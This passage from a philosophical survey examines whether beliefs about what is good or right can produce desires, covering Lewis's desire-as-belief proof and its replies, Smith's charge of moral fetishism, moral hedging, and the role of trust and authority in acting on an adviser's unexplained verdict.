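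Hájek and Pettit add that making the desire only roughly equal to the belief, or proportional to it, would not help, because either can be much greater than the other. Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis rather than the standard rule for revising probabilities.

### Making the belief conditional

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a different equation:

V(A) = P(G given A).

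Both sides now depend only on cases where A is true, so the sister's desire stays at 1/2 when she learns "A or G", and the proof no longer works.

Lewis answered in a second paper, *Desire as belief II* (1996), that Price's version turns into something else. Consider a possible world described completely, including everything about what is good in it. The description already settles whether it would be good for that world to be the actual one, so its value is either 1 or 0. Averaging over the worlds where A is true then gives

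V(A) = P(the actual world is a good one, given A).

Lewis called this Desire by Necessity. On this view, every rational agent wants the world to be good, and wants anything else only insofar as it makes a good world likely. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, quotes Lewis's verdict that this is anti-Humeanism "but not the right form". The anti-Humean was supposed to show how beliefs give people desires, but here beliefs only direct a desire that no rational person can lack, much as Smith's desire-rationalists suppose.

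Campbell replies that the good worlds need not be the same for everyone. Each rational agent might have their own standard, so two people with the same beliefs could still want different things. This avoids positing a desire that everyone shares. But Ines would still have had her standard before Tom spoke, and it would work just like a standing desire for whatever met it.

Campbell also argues that Lewis's original proof fails. If the original thesis were true, he says, P(G) would be the conditional probability that something good happens given A. It would then always equal P(G given A), so the sister could not have the probabilities in the table. This argument seems too close to conceding Lewis's point, because those probabilities look reasonable and a thesis that rules them out needs independent support. Lewis had also argued in earlier work that no proposition can have a probability that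 always matches a conditional one. Campbell answers that this would be a different, and disputed, argument against the thesis.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it holds G fixed while the agent's probabilities change. If "refusing would be good" expresses a different proposition after the sister hears the news, the new one may have a probability of exactly 1/2. Lewis had considered this reply and called it too easy, since some proposition will nearly always have the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that established theories in ethics make evaluative words depend on someone's state of mind. Subjectivists think that "this is good" means "I approve of this", and some consequentialists think that the right act for a person is the one that produces the most expected good by their own estimates.

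Neither theory fits Tom's advice very well. If he is only reporting his own approval, Ines can accept what he says without thinking that refusing is good in *her* sense. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume they have similar minds can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, so Tom's approval could still be evidence for her. More strangely, the consequentialist theory implies that Tom's statement that refusing was right for Ines would have been false when he made it and would have become true only when she believed him, because accepting the job was best by her own estimates before he spoke.

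### Separating facts from values

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) keeps G fixed and distinguishes ordinary facts from facts about value. It describes agents who treat the two as independent, so that learning an ordinary fact never changes their beliefs about value. For such agents, P(G) always equals P(G given A), provided G is purely about value and they learn only ordinary facts. This result doesn't cover the sister's news, because "A or G" is not an ordinary fact. If A and G are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason to insist that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged.

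Their construction shows that the thesis can be consistent, but it leaves little room for advice. Tom's saying something is an ordinary fact, so if G is purely about value, it could never change Ines's belief in G. More plausibly, G depends partly on whether the office will close. Then what Tom says can affect her belief, but Bradley and List's guarantee no longer applies.

### Is the first step of the proof true?

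In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Bradley and Stefánsson reject the claim that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn A. If you are already almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly exciting. The more certain you become of something, the closer its value gets to neutral.

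They nevertheless reject the simple thesis for another reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob both fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, so according to the thesis you want this to a degree close to 1. You want both friends saved about twice as much as you want Ann saved, but no probability can exceed 1. The thesis wrongly equates how sure you are that something would be good with how good you think it would be.

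Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by making an agent's desire for A equal to A's expected goodness, which is the sum of each level of goodness the world might have multiplied by its probability given A. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this, since they can still disagree about whether a world is good because of people's desires. This account may also have a problem, because *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases.

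Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997), suggest measuring desire by what an act would cause rather than by what it would be evidence for. Learning A can then change A's value, which blocks the proof. But J. Robert G. Williams, in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010), shows that the problem returns on some standard formulations. For example, the two measures agree if an agent is certain how outcomes depend on the act. Williams would rather question whether, for every proposition, a person can rationally learn it and nothing more. The remark to Ines's sister is ordinary enough, but she would probably also learn something else from it, such as what the speaker thinks of the firm.

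### Tom's verdict in numbers

Price's equation gives a simple model of how Tom's word affects Ines. A is now her own refusal, and G is still that refusing would be good. Before Tom speaks, she gives G a probability of 0.5. She thinks he would say "good" with probability 0.9 if refusing would be good, and 0.2 if it would not. Whether she actually refuses is independent of G and of his report taken together. Then:

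- The probability that Tom says "good" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
- The probability that he says it and is right is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- Once he has said it, the probability of G is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

Because A is independent of the rest, P(G given A) is also 0.82, and Ines's desire to refuse rises from 0.5 to 0.82 along with her belief. If Tom rings back to say he had confused two firms, she may decide he would have been just as likely to say "good" either way, and both figures return to 0.5. Lewis's original thesis gives the same results here. The two equations give different results only after news that makes A and G depend on each other, such as "A or G".

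The calculation doesn't include the closure. Ines needs only a view of how reliable Tom is and an initial opinion about the job. That opinion matters a good deal. If the job had looked so attractive that she gave G a probability of only 0.2, Tom's word would have raised it to about 0.53.

The model also leaves out how much better refusing would be. She can become confident from the word "good" alone that refusing is better, yet have little idea whether it matters much. On Broome's version, she would have to estimate how much better it is before her desire had any definite strength, perhaps from the fact that Tom thought it worth speaking up at all.

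The Ines who ticks "accept" resembles the amoralist in being unmoved by her own judgement. She trusts Tom as much as the letter-writer does and also reaches 0.82. But suppose she values every outcome at 0.5, whether it is good or not. Her desire to refuse is then 0.82 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as before. The letter-writer values good outcomes at 1 and the others at 0, so her desire to refuse is 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.82.

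Both women revise their probabilities correctly, and both have values that average as Jeffrey's theory requires. Ines, who is unmoved, violates Price's equation, but that equation is an extra requirement. Anyone who thinks she is irrational has to argue for the equation separately, as Smith does when he calls such a state of mind incoherent. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean can accept a requirement of this sort. Smith likewise wrote that Humeans need not deny that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to go together.

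Lewis's proof, if it succeeds, shows that Ines's desire to refuse cannot match her belief that refusing would be good after every piece of news she might receive. It does not show that she wanted anything before Tom spoke. The letter-writer's 1s and 0s could represent either a desire for whatever is good that she has had for years or a disposition to start wanting something when she comes to believe that it is good. The result of the calculation would be the same.

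## What does a person want when they do whatever they are told is right?

A long-standing desire for whatever is good would explain why Ines refused the job, but some philosophers think there is something wrong with people who act on desires like that. They usually have moral goodness in mind, so suppose that Tom's verdict is a moral one. The firm is about to poison a river, and the new office will run the plant that does it. Tom can't tell Ines this, so he says only that it would be wrong for her to take the job, and she declines.

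If she had known about the river, she could have refused the job for the sake of the people who drink from it, without thinking about right and wrong. But she doesn't know about the river or those people. She knows only that taking the job would be wrong, so it is natural to suppose that she wanted to avoid doing wrong, whatever the wrong might be.

### Two ways of wanting to do what is right

James Dreier's example "Kalista desires to do what is right" can mean two things. It may mean that Kalista wants to do various things that are in fact right, such as visiting a sick neighbour. These are de re moral desires, and she can have them without thinking of the visits as right. Or it may mean that she has a single desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. This is a de dicto moral desire, and she could have it with no idea what the right thing was, or while being badly mistaken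 about it. Carbonell (2013) points out in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* that if Kalista had this desire and thought it right to beat up homeless people, she would want to beat them up.

Ines's desire to refuse seems to fit both descriptions. Refusing is in fact right, but she may want to do it only because she wants to do right and Tom has told her what that involves. Hicks suggests in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* that anyone who wants to exclude such cases can also require that a de re desire not rest on a de dicto one. The dispute is about whether people want to do particular right things non-derivatively, or only as ways of doing right.

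### Smith's charge of fetishism

Michael Smith used the distinction in *The Moral Problem* (1994) to attack externalism about motivation. He imagines that he intends to vote for a libertarian party, and that a friend convinces him not only that he should vote for the social democrats but that his fundamental values were wrong. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for the social democrats. Smith argues as follows:

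1. When good and strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motivation reliably changes too.
2. Externalists cannot say that the new judgement guarantees the new motivation, so they need a desire that connects the two.
3. The voter's earlier political desires favoured the libertarians. The only desire that could lead him to change sides is a de dicto desire to do what is right.
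4. But good people care non-derivatively about honesty, about their friends and children, and about people getting what they deserve. To care about all this only because it is right is "a fetish or moral vice".
5. So externalists give a false picture of good people.

Smith objects that such a person is alienated from the things morality is about. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". On Smith's own view, the voter's new judgement gives him, insofar as he is rational, a new non-derivative desire, so he doesn't need a general desire to do right.

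In *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, Lillehammer (1997) argues that the fetishist must want it to be the case that *if* an act is right, they do it. Wanting to perform some right act isn't enough, since a single good deed would satisfy that desire. All the fetishist's other moral desires are merely instrumental to this conditional one, which makes the fetishist a rather extreme character.

Ines's motivation also follows her judgement, but Smith's alternative fits her less well than it fits the voter. The voter's friend has given him new values, which he can care about for their own sake, but Ines has no new values. If her belief gave her a non-derivative desire, it would presumably be a desire to turn down this job, and wanting that for its own sake is stranger than wanting to do what is right.

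### Is the desire to do right a vice?

Carbonell notes that Williams's husband isn't much like Smith's fetishist. The husband thinks both that this is his wife and that he may save her, whereas the fetishist has only the general moral thought. That general thought also isn't always one too many. If the man could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he certainly ought to ask whether saving her was permissible.

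Lillehammer describes people who rely on a de dicto desire because their other desires fail them:

- A man who has always thought morality undemanding comes to believe that he must sacrifice everything he has. He does it because it is right, before he has any direct desire to.
- A woman who is tired of her husband, and for the moment indifferent to his feelings, meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong, and her general desire to do right stops her.
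- A father discovers that his son is a murderer and reports him, knowing that the state will execute him.

It would be odd to insist that a good father must have a non-derivative desire to send his son to his death. Carbonell thinks the man facing the great sacrifice needn't even be at fault. If he has devoted his life to painting, say, it may be to his credit that he can't stop wanting to paint as soon as he decides he must give it up.

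The people in these examples know what makes the act right but cannot bring themselves to care about it enough. Ines may care a great deal about rivers and the people who live near them but lack information, so Smith's complaint about alienation hardly applies to her. Carbonell describes a similar use of the desire, as an "epistemic stopgap", when someone wants to vote rightly on the minimum wage but doesn't know which vote is right. The desire leads her to look into the question, and it can still move her once she has an answer, even if she hasn't acquired a direct desire to vote that way.

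Sigrún Svavarsdóttir accepts that a desire to be moral lies behind moral motivation, but denies that this makes anyone a fetishist. According to Wallace's (2001) commentary on her work, she thinks people can have this desire alongside non-derivative concerns for honesty or for other people, and that a derivative concern may become independent. Someone might begin visiting a neighbour out of duty and end up fond of him. For Svavarsdóttir, a real fetishist would refuse to consider any question about the grounds of morality. Ines acts without knowing the grounds of Tom's verdict, but she would be glad to hear them. Until she does, she doesn't know what there is to care about, so her desire to refuse can't easily become independent in the way Svavarsdóttir describes.

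Wallace makes a different charge of fetishism. He argues that if some people just happen to want to be moral, as others happen to like clams, we haven't explained why morality deserves their interest. He thinks that moral considerations are reasons, and that the desire to be moral is a fitting response to them. Svavarsdóttir (2001) replies that she was describing what moves people, not whether it ought to. If rationality requires people to be motivated by their moral judgements, and that motivation depends on the desire to be moral, then they ought to have the desire, even though it is contingent that they do. That seems right, so Wallace could be correct about what merits our concern without showing that Ines acted without a desire.

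### Wanting to want

*Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation* (Zhang 2021) describes Dreier's proposal for how externalists can avoid relying on a de dicto desire to do right. Dreier suggests that ordinary people have a second-order desire to *desire* to do what they judge right. When David decides that it is right to stop using chimps in medical research, this produces a first-order desire to stop. That desire then works by itself. It can lead him to look for substitutes or to dissuade other researchers, and it isn't conditional on stopping being right.

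This independence makes David look better than a fetishist, but it would be a drawback in Ines. If her desire to refuse no longer depended on her thinking it right, she might still want to refuse after Tom admitted his mistake, at least until her second-order desire produced a new desire. Her desire also couldn't lead to others as David's does. David can look for other ways to prevent what he is trying to prevent because he knows what it is, whereas Ines doesn't know whether she should also warn her friends against the firm, avoid other firms like it, or just stay out of that one office.

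Zhang objects that any rational person must have the second-order desire, because it makes their various moral desires more unified, much as a general desire for cheap and convenient travel makes sense of taking the bus to work and flying abroad. Dreier's externalism would then become a kind of internalism. But this objection is convincing only for people who already have moral desires to unify. Patrick, who agrees that he ought to help the persecuted stranger but can't be bothered, might have none, and it is hard to see why wanting to have them would make him more coherent.

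Lillehammer thinks externalists can do without both kinds of general desire. They can say that moral beliefs sometimes directly cause non-derivative desires and sometimes don't, and that people needn't be irrational when they don't. They can then reserve the words "good and strong-willed" for people in whom this happens reliably. But an externalist who says this has given up the Humean theory, because a belief would produce a desire on its own. Lillehammer also objects to Smith's practicality requirement, which says that anyone unmoved by their own moral judgement is irrational, however terrible the judgement. Lillehammer thinks that being motivated by one's moral judgements no matter what they were would be a fetish too. Someone who did *whatever* others told them was right, and could not recoil from any of it, would be a good example.

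Carbonell connects the charge of fetishism with the question whether an act's being right is itself a reason to do it. On a "buck-passing" account, calling an act right only reports that other considerations favour it, so its rightness is not a further reason. Rightness is then like a "positive" result on a blood test, which adds nothing to the antibodies it reports. Carbonell is inclined to think that rightness does add something, as a final grade does when it reflects a judgement about how much each essay should count. But even if she is mistaken, someone who cannot see the antibodies has every reason to pay attention to the test result. Likewise, Ines has good reason to care about the word "wrong", since it is her only connection with the river.

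So Smith's argument is weakest when someone is told what is right but not why. He needs good people not to depend on a de dicto desire to do what is right, but a good person in Ines's position could depend on one without any fault. Her belief may still have produced her desire to refuse, as Smith thinks, but he can't establish that by arguing that depending on a de dicto desire would reflect badly on her.

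### Is the desire sometimes necessary?

Aboodi (2017), in *One Thought Too Few*, goes further and argues that people sometimes need a de dicto motive to respond well. In the paper's example, Simona is a leader who will face an important choice next week. What she should do depends on whether equality is valuable in itself, as she has believed until now, and she has good reason to re-examine that belief. Her only chance to do so is tomorrow afternoon, and she must set the time aside in advance. But she is more curious about whether states can have property rights on the moon, which has no bearing on anything she must do soon.

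It seems clear that Simona should reserve the afternoon for thinking about whether equality matters. Curiosity alone might lead her to think about the moon all week. Her concern for equality doesn't give her a good reason to start an open-minded inquiry either, because she can't expect the inquiry to promote equality. A wish to make the right choice next week would easily explain her decision. Aboodi imagines another Simona, who wants her moral beliefs to be true for the sake of truth and who automatically acquires fitting de re desires whenever those beliefs change. Even she would have nothing to make her examine the right belief at the right time.

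Aboodi's conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because he counts more motives as de dicto than Smith's critics usually do. He includes wanting to do whatever fits best with all one's values, and wanting to do whatever good deliberation would recommend. Smith could say that he never objected to such motives, but externalists could then use them to explain the voter's change of mind. The voter would switch because he has learned that a libertarian vote doesn't fit his values after all, and he wants to do what fits them best.

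Simona's case is about deciding to find out what is right. A shorter argument by Arnon Keren, which Aboodi quotes from an unpublished manuscript, also covers acting on the answer. Keren argues that we ought to want to know what our obligations are, because we don't know all of them. Someone with no desire to do what is right, whatever it turns out to be, either doesn't want to know their obligations or wants to know them but doesn't want to act on that knowledge. Keren says that either is a moral failing.

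Aboodi thinks Keren has overlooked a possibility. Learning what one's obligation is, or the process of learning it, might cause a new non-derivative desire to fulfil it, with no de dicto desire behind it. For example, a man with no general interest in doing right might read about how farmers keep hens in small cages, conclude that he shouldn't buy the eggs, and find that he has started to care about the hens. (Aboodi also points out that a person may want to know their obligations for the sake of a principle they already hold, as a follower of Kant might want to know what the categorical imperative requires.)

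### What could Ines come to care about?

The man cares about the hens because he has read about hens, but Ines learned of her obligation from a single sentence that mentions only the job. That sentence might have caused a non-derivative desire to refuse, but the desire would be as strange as the one Smith's view seemed to give her. The possibility Aboodi raises is therefore much less plausible when someone learns of an obligation from an unexplained verdict.

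But she could want something other than the bare refusal or rightness in general. She might suppose that Tom has seen some harm coming, and want no part in it, whoever the victims are. A driver whose passenger shouts that he must stop will likewise brake because he is afraid of hitting whatever is in front of the car. As with a de dicto moral desire, the person doesn't know what in particular would satisfy these desires. But they are desires to avoid hurting people, and it would be odd to call them a fetish.

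But "wrong" covers much more than harm. The firm might have offered her a post it had promised to someone else, or might want her only so it can mislead its clients about who does the work. Ines could care about all these possibilities, and several of them together might move her to refuse. We can test whether they do by supposing that Tom adds, "Nobody will be hurt, cheated or lied to, but it's still wrong." If she would now take the job, her refusal depended on these more particular concerns. If she would still refuse, either a de dicto desire or her belief by itself can be enough to move her.

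Lerner (2018), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Motivation*, describes someone who is less able to guess. Painfree has never felt pain. He is wondering whether to torture some puppies for fun when the village's moral expert tells him that there is an experience called pain, and that how it feels bears on whether torturing them would be right. A bus hits the expert before he can explain further. Painfree then accepts a sadist's offer to show him what pain feels like. Lerner argues that Painfree must be acting on a desire to do what is right for its own sake, because he knows nothing about pain that could appeal to any of his other concerns. Lerner thinks we act on the same desire when we defer to recovering addicts about how to treat people with addictions, or to war veterans about how to treat prisoners of war.

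This doesn't seem to follow. People who ask recovering addicts for advice often care about somebody who is addicted. Even Painfree could want the puppies' lives to go well for them and suspect that pain affects this. He can worry about their pain for their sake even though he can't imagine what it is.

Lerner's other example is harder to explain this way. Delilah owns a factory farm and knows everything about what goes on there and its effects, but she hasn't made up her mind whether running it is wrong. She decides to think it over. She can't be worried about a harm she hasn't discovered, so Lerner concludes that she wants to do what is right as such.

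Suppose Delilah instead asks a wise friend, who says only that she should close the farm. She has an unexplained verdict too, but she already knows how the animals live, and the verdict might make her start to mind. This is the kind of change Aboodi had in mind in his reply to Keren. Ines, by contrast, can worry about whatever Tom has seen that she hasn't, but she doesn't know of anything in particular she could start to care about. What an unexplained verdict leads someone to want may therefore depend on whether they lack the facts or only fail to see the moral importance of facts they already know.

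### Steak, tofu and playing safe

In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Brian Weatherson used Smith's charge to criticise a kind of moral caution that philosophers call hedging. In his example, Martha would rather have steak than tofu. She has studied the arguments about eating meat and decided that it is permissible, though she isn't certain. If she orders the tofu in case she is wrong, she is hedging. Weatherson denies that ordering the steak would be reckless in the way that it is reckless to put a powder in a cake when it is probably sweetener but might be arsenic. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the example she has no need to, so she could only be giving up the steak out of concern for morality as such.

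If Ines only half trusted Tom, she might be in a similar position. She might think the job was probably fine and still turn it down to be safe.

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, replies that Martha could be acting for the cow's sake. If she thinks there is an even chance that animal suffering matters morally, this may give her some motivation not to cause it, though less than certainty would. She would probably explain her choice by saying that eating meat might be very wrong. But Sepielli thinks she would say this because mentioning only the cow would suggest she had made up her mind. She could also be anxious not to do something tantamount to murder, which is more specific than being anxious not to do wrong.

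The reply works better for Martha's case than for Ines's. Martha knows which feature of her dinner might matter but doubts that it does. Ines may be confident that something about the job matters without knowing what it is. Still, Ines could care about each thing Tom might have seen, and care more about the ones he is more likely to have seen.

Sepielli also argues that a concern with rightness as such is not a bad motive in someone who is uncertain. People can care directly about others when they are sure what matters, and fall back on a general concern when they are not. The alternative is what he calls a "leap of faith", which hardly shows better character. And even if hedgers did have bad motives, that wouldn't mean they shouldn't hedge, since we don't tell people to avoid an otherwise sensible act just because they would do it for a bad reason.

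Weatherson agrees that thinking about moral questions is good, but says that people who do so are trying to reconcile their own values, not to discover something about "the good". Aboodi points out that Martha could hedge for the same purpose. She may think that eating meat probably fits her values best, but with a significant chance that it doesn't. If wanting to reconcile her values is an acceptable motive for thinking about the question, it should also be an acceptable motive for ordering tofu.

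Hicks defends hedging even for those who think that an act deserves moral credit only if the agent responds to genuine moral reasons. Suppose a corrupt representative is blocking just laws. Voters have a reason to remove the representative or, if they can't, to look for the next best way of getting the laws passed. Moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, and a person who can't resolve it may have a genuine moral reason to take the safer course. In hedging, they respond to that reason. Tom's promise of secrecy could be seen as a similar obstacle, since it keeps Ines from seeing for herself why she should refuse. Relying on his word may be the next best thing, though this doesn't settle how much credit she deserves for doing so.

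### Advice about one's own good

In the original story, Tom was worried about Ines's career, not a river. If Ines refused because she wanted whatever was best for herself, was that desire a fetish too?

Weatherson thinks it is unreasonable to care about one's own welfare apart from the things that make it up. He describes Bob, who is deciding whether to stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob is quite confident that going would be no better for him, but he gives a little credence to a theory that appreciating art is part of well-being. Weatherson denies that the slight chance that this theory is true gives Bob any reason to go, and thinks it would be unnatural for him to go for that reason.

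Bob does sound rather odd, but he is unsure what well-being consists in, and Ines has no such doubt. She wants ordinary things, including a job that lasts, and Tom knows a fact about the firm that affects whether she will get them. She is more like a patient who takes tablets because the doctor says they will do her good. Nobody thinks the patient would be a better person if she cared about her blood chemistry for its own sake.

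Smith's charge also seems to apply only when the fetishist fails to care properly about someone or something. The husband who saves his wife only because it is right doesn't care enough about *her*. The same could be said of a man who saw his friends only because he had read that friendship was healthy. But if Ines turns down a job because it would be bad for her, she isn't failing to care properly about anyone.

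A Humean can therefore say that Ines had a general desire for her own good without implying anything bad about her. The thought that something she already cared about was at stake may have been enough to move her, so she needn't have desired her own good as such.

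## Does trusting an adviser supply the motivation?

Ines turned the job down on Tom's word because she trusts him. She probably wouldn't have done so on a stranger's word. So far her trust has explained only why she believed him, but it may also explain why she acted.

Edward Hinchman's account of advice suggests as much. In *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), he observes that advisers often just help people act on reasons they already have, for example by giving them useful information or cheering them up. But sometimes the other person seems to have no reason to do what the adviser thinks they should, and the adviser has to give them one. She might use threats or flattery, but Hinchman thinks she can also do it without manipulation, by inviting the person to trust her.

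### Advice as an invitation

Hinchman says that if Stephen tells Anna to be kinder, he is commanding her. If he told her *that* she ought to be kinder, she could believe or disbelieve him, so he would be giving testimony and perhaps advice. Hinchman deliberately gives Stephen flawed motives and concedes that the balance of power between the two is unsavoury. Power makes it hard to tell what Anna is responding to. If she becomes kinder only because she is afraid of Stephen, she has given in to pressure rather than accepted an invitation to trust him.

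Hinchman holds that an adviser has judged the matter for herself and speaks out of care for the hearer. Suppose a cousin at the firm had told Tom that Ines ought to refuse, and Tom only passed this on. Tom would be inviting Ines to trust him about what the cousin thought, but not about the job.

An adviser can also be right and still let someone down. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman imagines a self-absorbed adviser who gives the right advice only because her own needs happen to resemble the other person's. If Tom was thinking about what *he* would want from a job, he betrayed Ines's trust, even if she was right to refuse.

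The same paper contrasts trusting people with merely relying on them. Ines would merely be relying on Tom if she had kept a record of his predictions about architecture firms and accepted this one because the record was good. If she trusts him, she can accept what he says without such evidence, though she would stop if she learned something that counted against him.

### When is it reasonable to trust?

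Hinchman sets two conditions for Ines's trust to be reasonable. She needs some evidence that Tom is not advising her purely out of self-interest, and there must be no good evidence that he is untrustworthy, or at least none that she has or ought to have. If Tom has applied for the same job and she could easily have found out, her ignorance does not make her trust reasonable.

People can be untrustworthy in this sense because they are incompetent. Parents may care enormously about their grown-up children but have no idea what is good for them. The advice itself can also be a sign that the adviser is untrustworthy, as when someone who hardly knows you has firm opinions about your daily routine.

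If both conditions hold, Ines may trust Tom without first checking that he is a good judge of careers. Karen Jones has argued against making trust the default in moral matters. Hinchman answers that people who take morality seriously must be very alert to signs that they should not take a piece of advice, but need not look for such signs. He accepts that in a community where few people give competent or caring advice, one would need positive evidence about each adviser. His test is a man who used to sit on a park bench under a sign that said "Free Advice". If this man's advice would give passers-by some reason to follow it, they probably live among fairly trustworthy people.

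### Adam

Hinchman claims that when trust is reasonable and the adviser deserves it, the person who trusts can gain a reason that is independent of their existing motives. He later adds, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, that such a reason depends on the adviser's reliability and not on the trust itself. So if Tom has confused two firms, Ines gains no reason to refuse, but she still writes the letter. An account of how trust gives people reasons therefore doesn't yet explain how trust motivates them to act.

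Hinchman's example of Adam, who cares too little about himself, bears more directly on motivation. A friend at a reunion tells Adam that he ought to see a doctor, and he goes because he trusts her. One might object that he must care about himself a little, or he would never have got dressed for the reunion. Hinchman replies that the friend does not have to draw on that remaining self-care to influence him. He thinks trust can give people what Nagel called a motivated desire without relying on an earlier desire.

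The example makes it plausible that people can act on advice about their own good without being motivated by a wish for it. But Adam might want something else, such as not to let his friend down. We could rule this out by supposing that he still goes even though his friend is about to emigrate and will never learn what he did. A Humean could then suggest that he wanted to do whatever he ought to do, and nothing in the story excludes that.

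### Could Williams count trust as a motive?

Williams could reply that Adam's trust was already part of his motivational set, since the set includes loyalties and dispositions as well as desires. Adam was disposed to listen to his friend, and she made use of that disposition.

That may well be why Adam goes to the doctor, but the reply weakens the claim that people's reasons depend on their motivation. If a capacity for reasonable trust counts as part of someone's motivation, it is hard to see why the ability to follow an argument should not count too. The claim would then mean little more than that people have only the reasons they are able to respond to, which plenty of Williams's opponents could accept. Even Hinchman suggests that people whose capacity for trust is impaired are to some extent beyond the reach of morality, so he too makes morality's reach depend on a person's psychology,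 though on an ability rather than a want.

Williams can keep his thesis from becoming empty by distinguishing being moved by advice from having the reason the adviser says one has. Owen Wingrave's trust in his uncle might lead him to the recruiting office, but Williams can say that it did so by giving him a false belief about his reasons.

Williams would have to say something similar about Adam. In *Internal and external reasons*, he considers a person who needs medicine but has no interest in preserving their health and could not acquire one by deliberating. He says this person has no internal reason to take the medicine, but adds that we are seldom sure of such a case because we suspect that at some level the person must want to be well. Even if the person were also disposed to trust, the medicine would still not serve anything they want. Hinchman can say that Adam gains a reason to see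 the doctor by reasonably trusting a reliable friend. So Hinchman and Williams still disagree about Adam's reasons, even if they agree that his trust helped to motivate him.

### Optimism, belief or a readiness to rely

Whether trust is a motive in any narrower sense depends on what trust is. In *Trust and Belief*, Keren divides theories of trust by whether they require a belief about the trusted person.

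Trust as Jones describes it does not supply the motivation. She thinks trust is an affective attitude of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence. Like an emotion, it makes people notice some things and ignore others, so Ines may readily see Tom's kindness and dismiss a rumour that he is careless with facts. Williams would include this attitude in Ines's motivational set, but optimism about Tom is not an inclination to do anything about the job. Someone can be optimistic about their dentist's goodwill and skill and still keep missing appointments. If Ines's optimism leads her to refuse, it presumably does so by making her believe what Tom says, which leaves open how that belief motivates her.

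Richard Holton thinks that trusting someone means relying on them while being prepared to feel betrayed if they let you down. This readiness would explain why Ines would be furious with Tom if he turned out to have lied, but it does less to explain why she wrote the letter.

Klemens Kappel suggests that trusting a speaker may simply be a disposition to accept what they say as true. We could extend this to advice and say that trusting an adviser is a disposition to *do* what they advise, so that trust would contain a motive by definition. But Ines could have this disposition without believing anything Tom said, just as Howell could wear the shirt his wife recommended without having any view about how it looked.

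Keren argues that trust does require believing that the other person is trustworthy, but that it also requires responding to what he calls pre-emptive reasons, which are reasons against taking certain precautions or weighing the evidence for oneself. If Sandy says "take my word for it" and we believe her without considering anything else, she can't complain that we should have looked at all the evidence. Evelyn could fairly make that complaint if she had merely shown us some very good evidence and we looked no further. Similarly, if Ines trusts Tom, she has a reason not to ring the firm's former employees to check what he told her.

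Philosophers who deny that trust requires belief point to ways the two seem to differ. People who trust a friend tend to dismiss an accusation that she has embezzled money, often without much evidence that it is false. Reflecting too much on why one trusts somebody can also destroy the trust, whereas reflecting on good evidence usually strengthens a belief. Keren's pre-emptive reasons can explain both differences. If Ines has a reason not to weigh the evidence about Tom for herself, it is not surprising that her trust resists some evidence and weakens when she insists on examining everything.

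Parents who leave their teenage daughter in charge of the house are a harder case for Keren. The daughter has failed at this sort of thing before, and her parents hope that being trusted will make her more responsible. They seem to trust her without believing that she is trustworthy. Similarly, Ines might follow Tom's advice, even though he had misled her in the past, to show that she had forgiven him. Her motive would be to mend the friendship. But in *The Reasons of Trust*, Hieronymi argues that reasons which show trust to be useful or valuable are not the reasons for which one trusts a particular person. If Hieronymi is right, Ines does not fully trust Tom about the job when she acts only to mend the friendship.

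Keren's best argument concerns trust in what people say. Whenever we take a speaker's word for something, we believe it. Emotions are not so regularly connected with belief, since someone can be afraid of a spider without thinking it dangerous. So if trust were only a feeling of optimism, we would expect people sometimes to take a speaker's word for something without believing it. Keren also points out that Ines can go on believing something while knowing that she believes it only because she trusts Tom. That makes sense if she thinks he is trustworthy, because his saying it is then good evidence that it is true.

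This seems to be the best account of how Ines comes to believe that she ought to refuse, but on this account her trust gives her no new motive. She has one more belief, about Tom, and she skips certain checks. Her trust may stop her from putting off the letter while she makes enquiries, but only if she is already inclined to write it.

Trust might still play a part after Ines has concluded that she ought to refuse. In *Trust and Will* (2019), Hinchman argues that people also need to trust themselves. Someone who trusts her own judgement that she ought to do something forms the intention to do it without reconsidering the question. If she always wanted evidence that her judgement was reliable, she would also need to assess her judgement of that evidence, and so on forever. On this view, Ines believes she ought to refuse because she trusts Tom, and she then forms the intention to refuse because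 she trusts her own judgement.

Self-trust of this kind is more like the normal step from judgement to intention that Scanlon describes than like a desire. A lack of it would explain why someone who doubted her own conclusions kept hesitating over the firm's form. It does not explain the case where Ines ticks "accept", because she has no such doubts.

### Raz on authority

People also do as they are told because someone is in charge of them. Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), describes Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend urges him to disobey and gives weighty reasons. Jeremy admits the friend may have a case, but says it doesn't matter, because orders are orders.

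Raz thinks that an order like this gives Jeremy two reasons. First, it is a reason to take the van. This reason is content-independent, because its force doesn't come from any merit in taking the van. If the officer had told him to guard it, he would have had a reason to guard it. (An officer can't give a soldier a reason to do just anything.) The order is also an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, such as the tradesman's need for his van. It doesn't outweigh those reasons, and Jeremy may think about them as much as he likes, provided he doesn't act on them.

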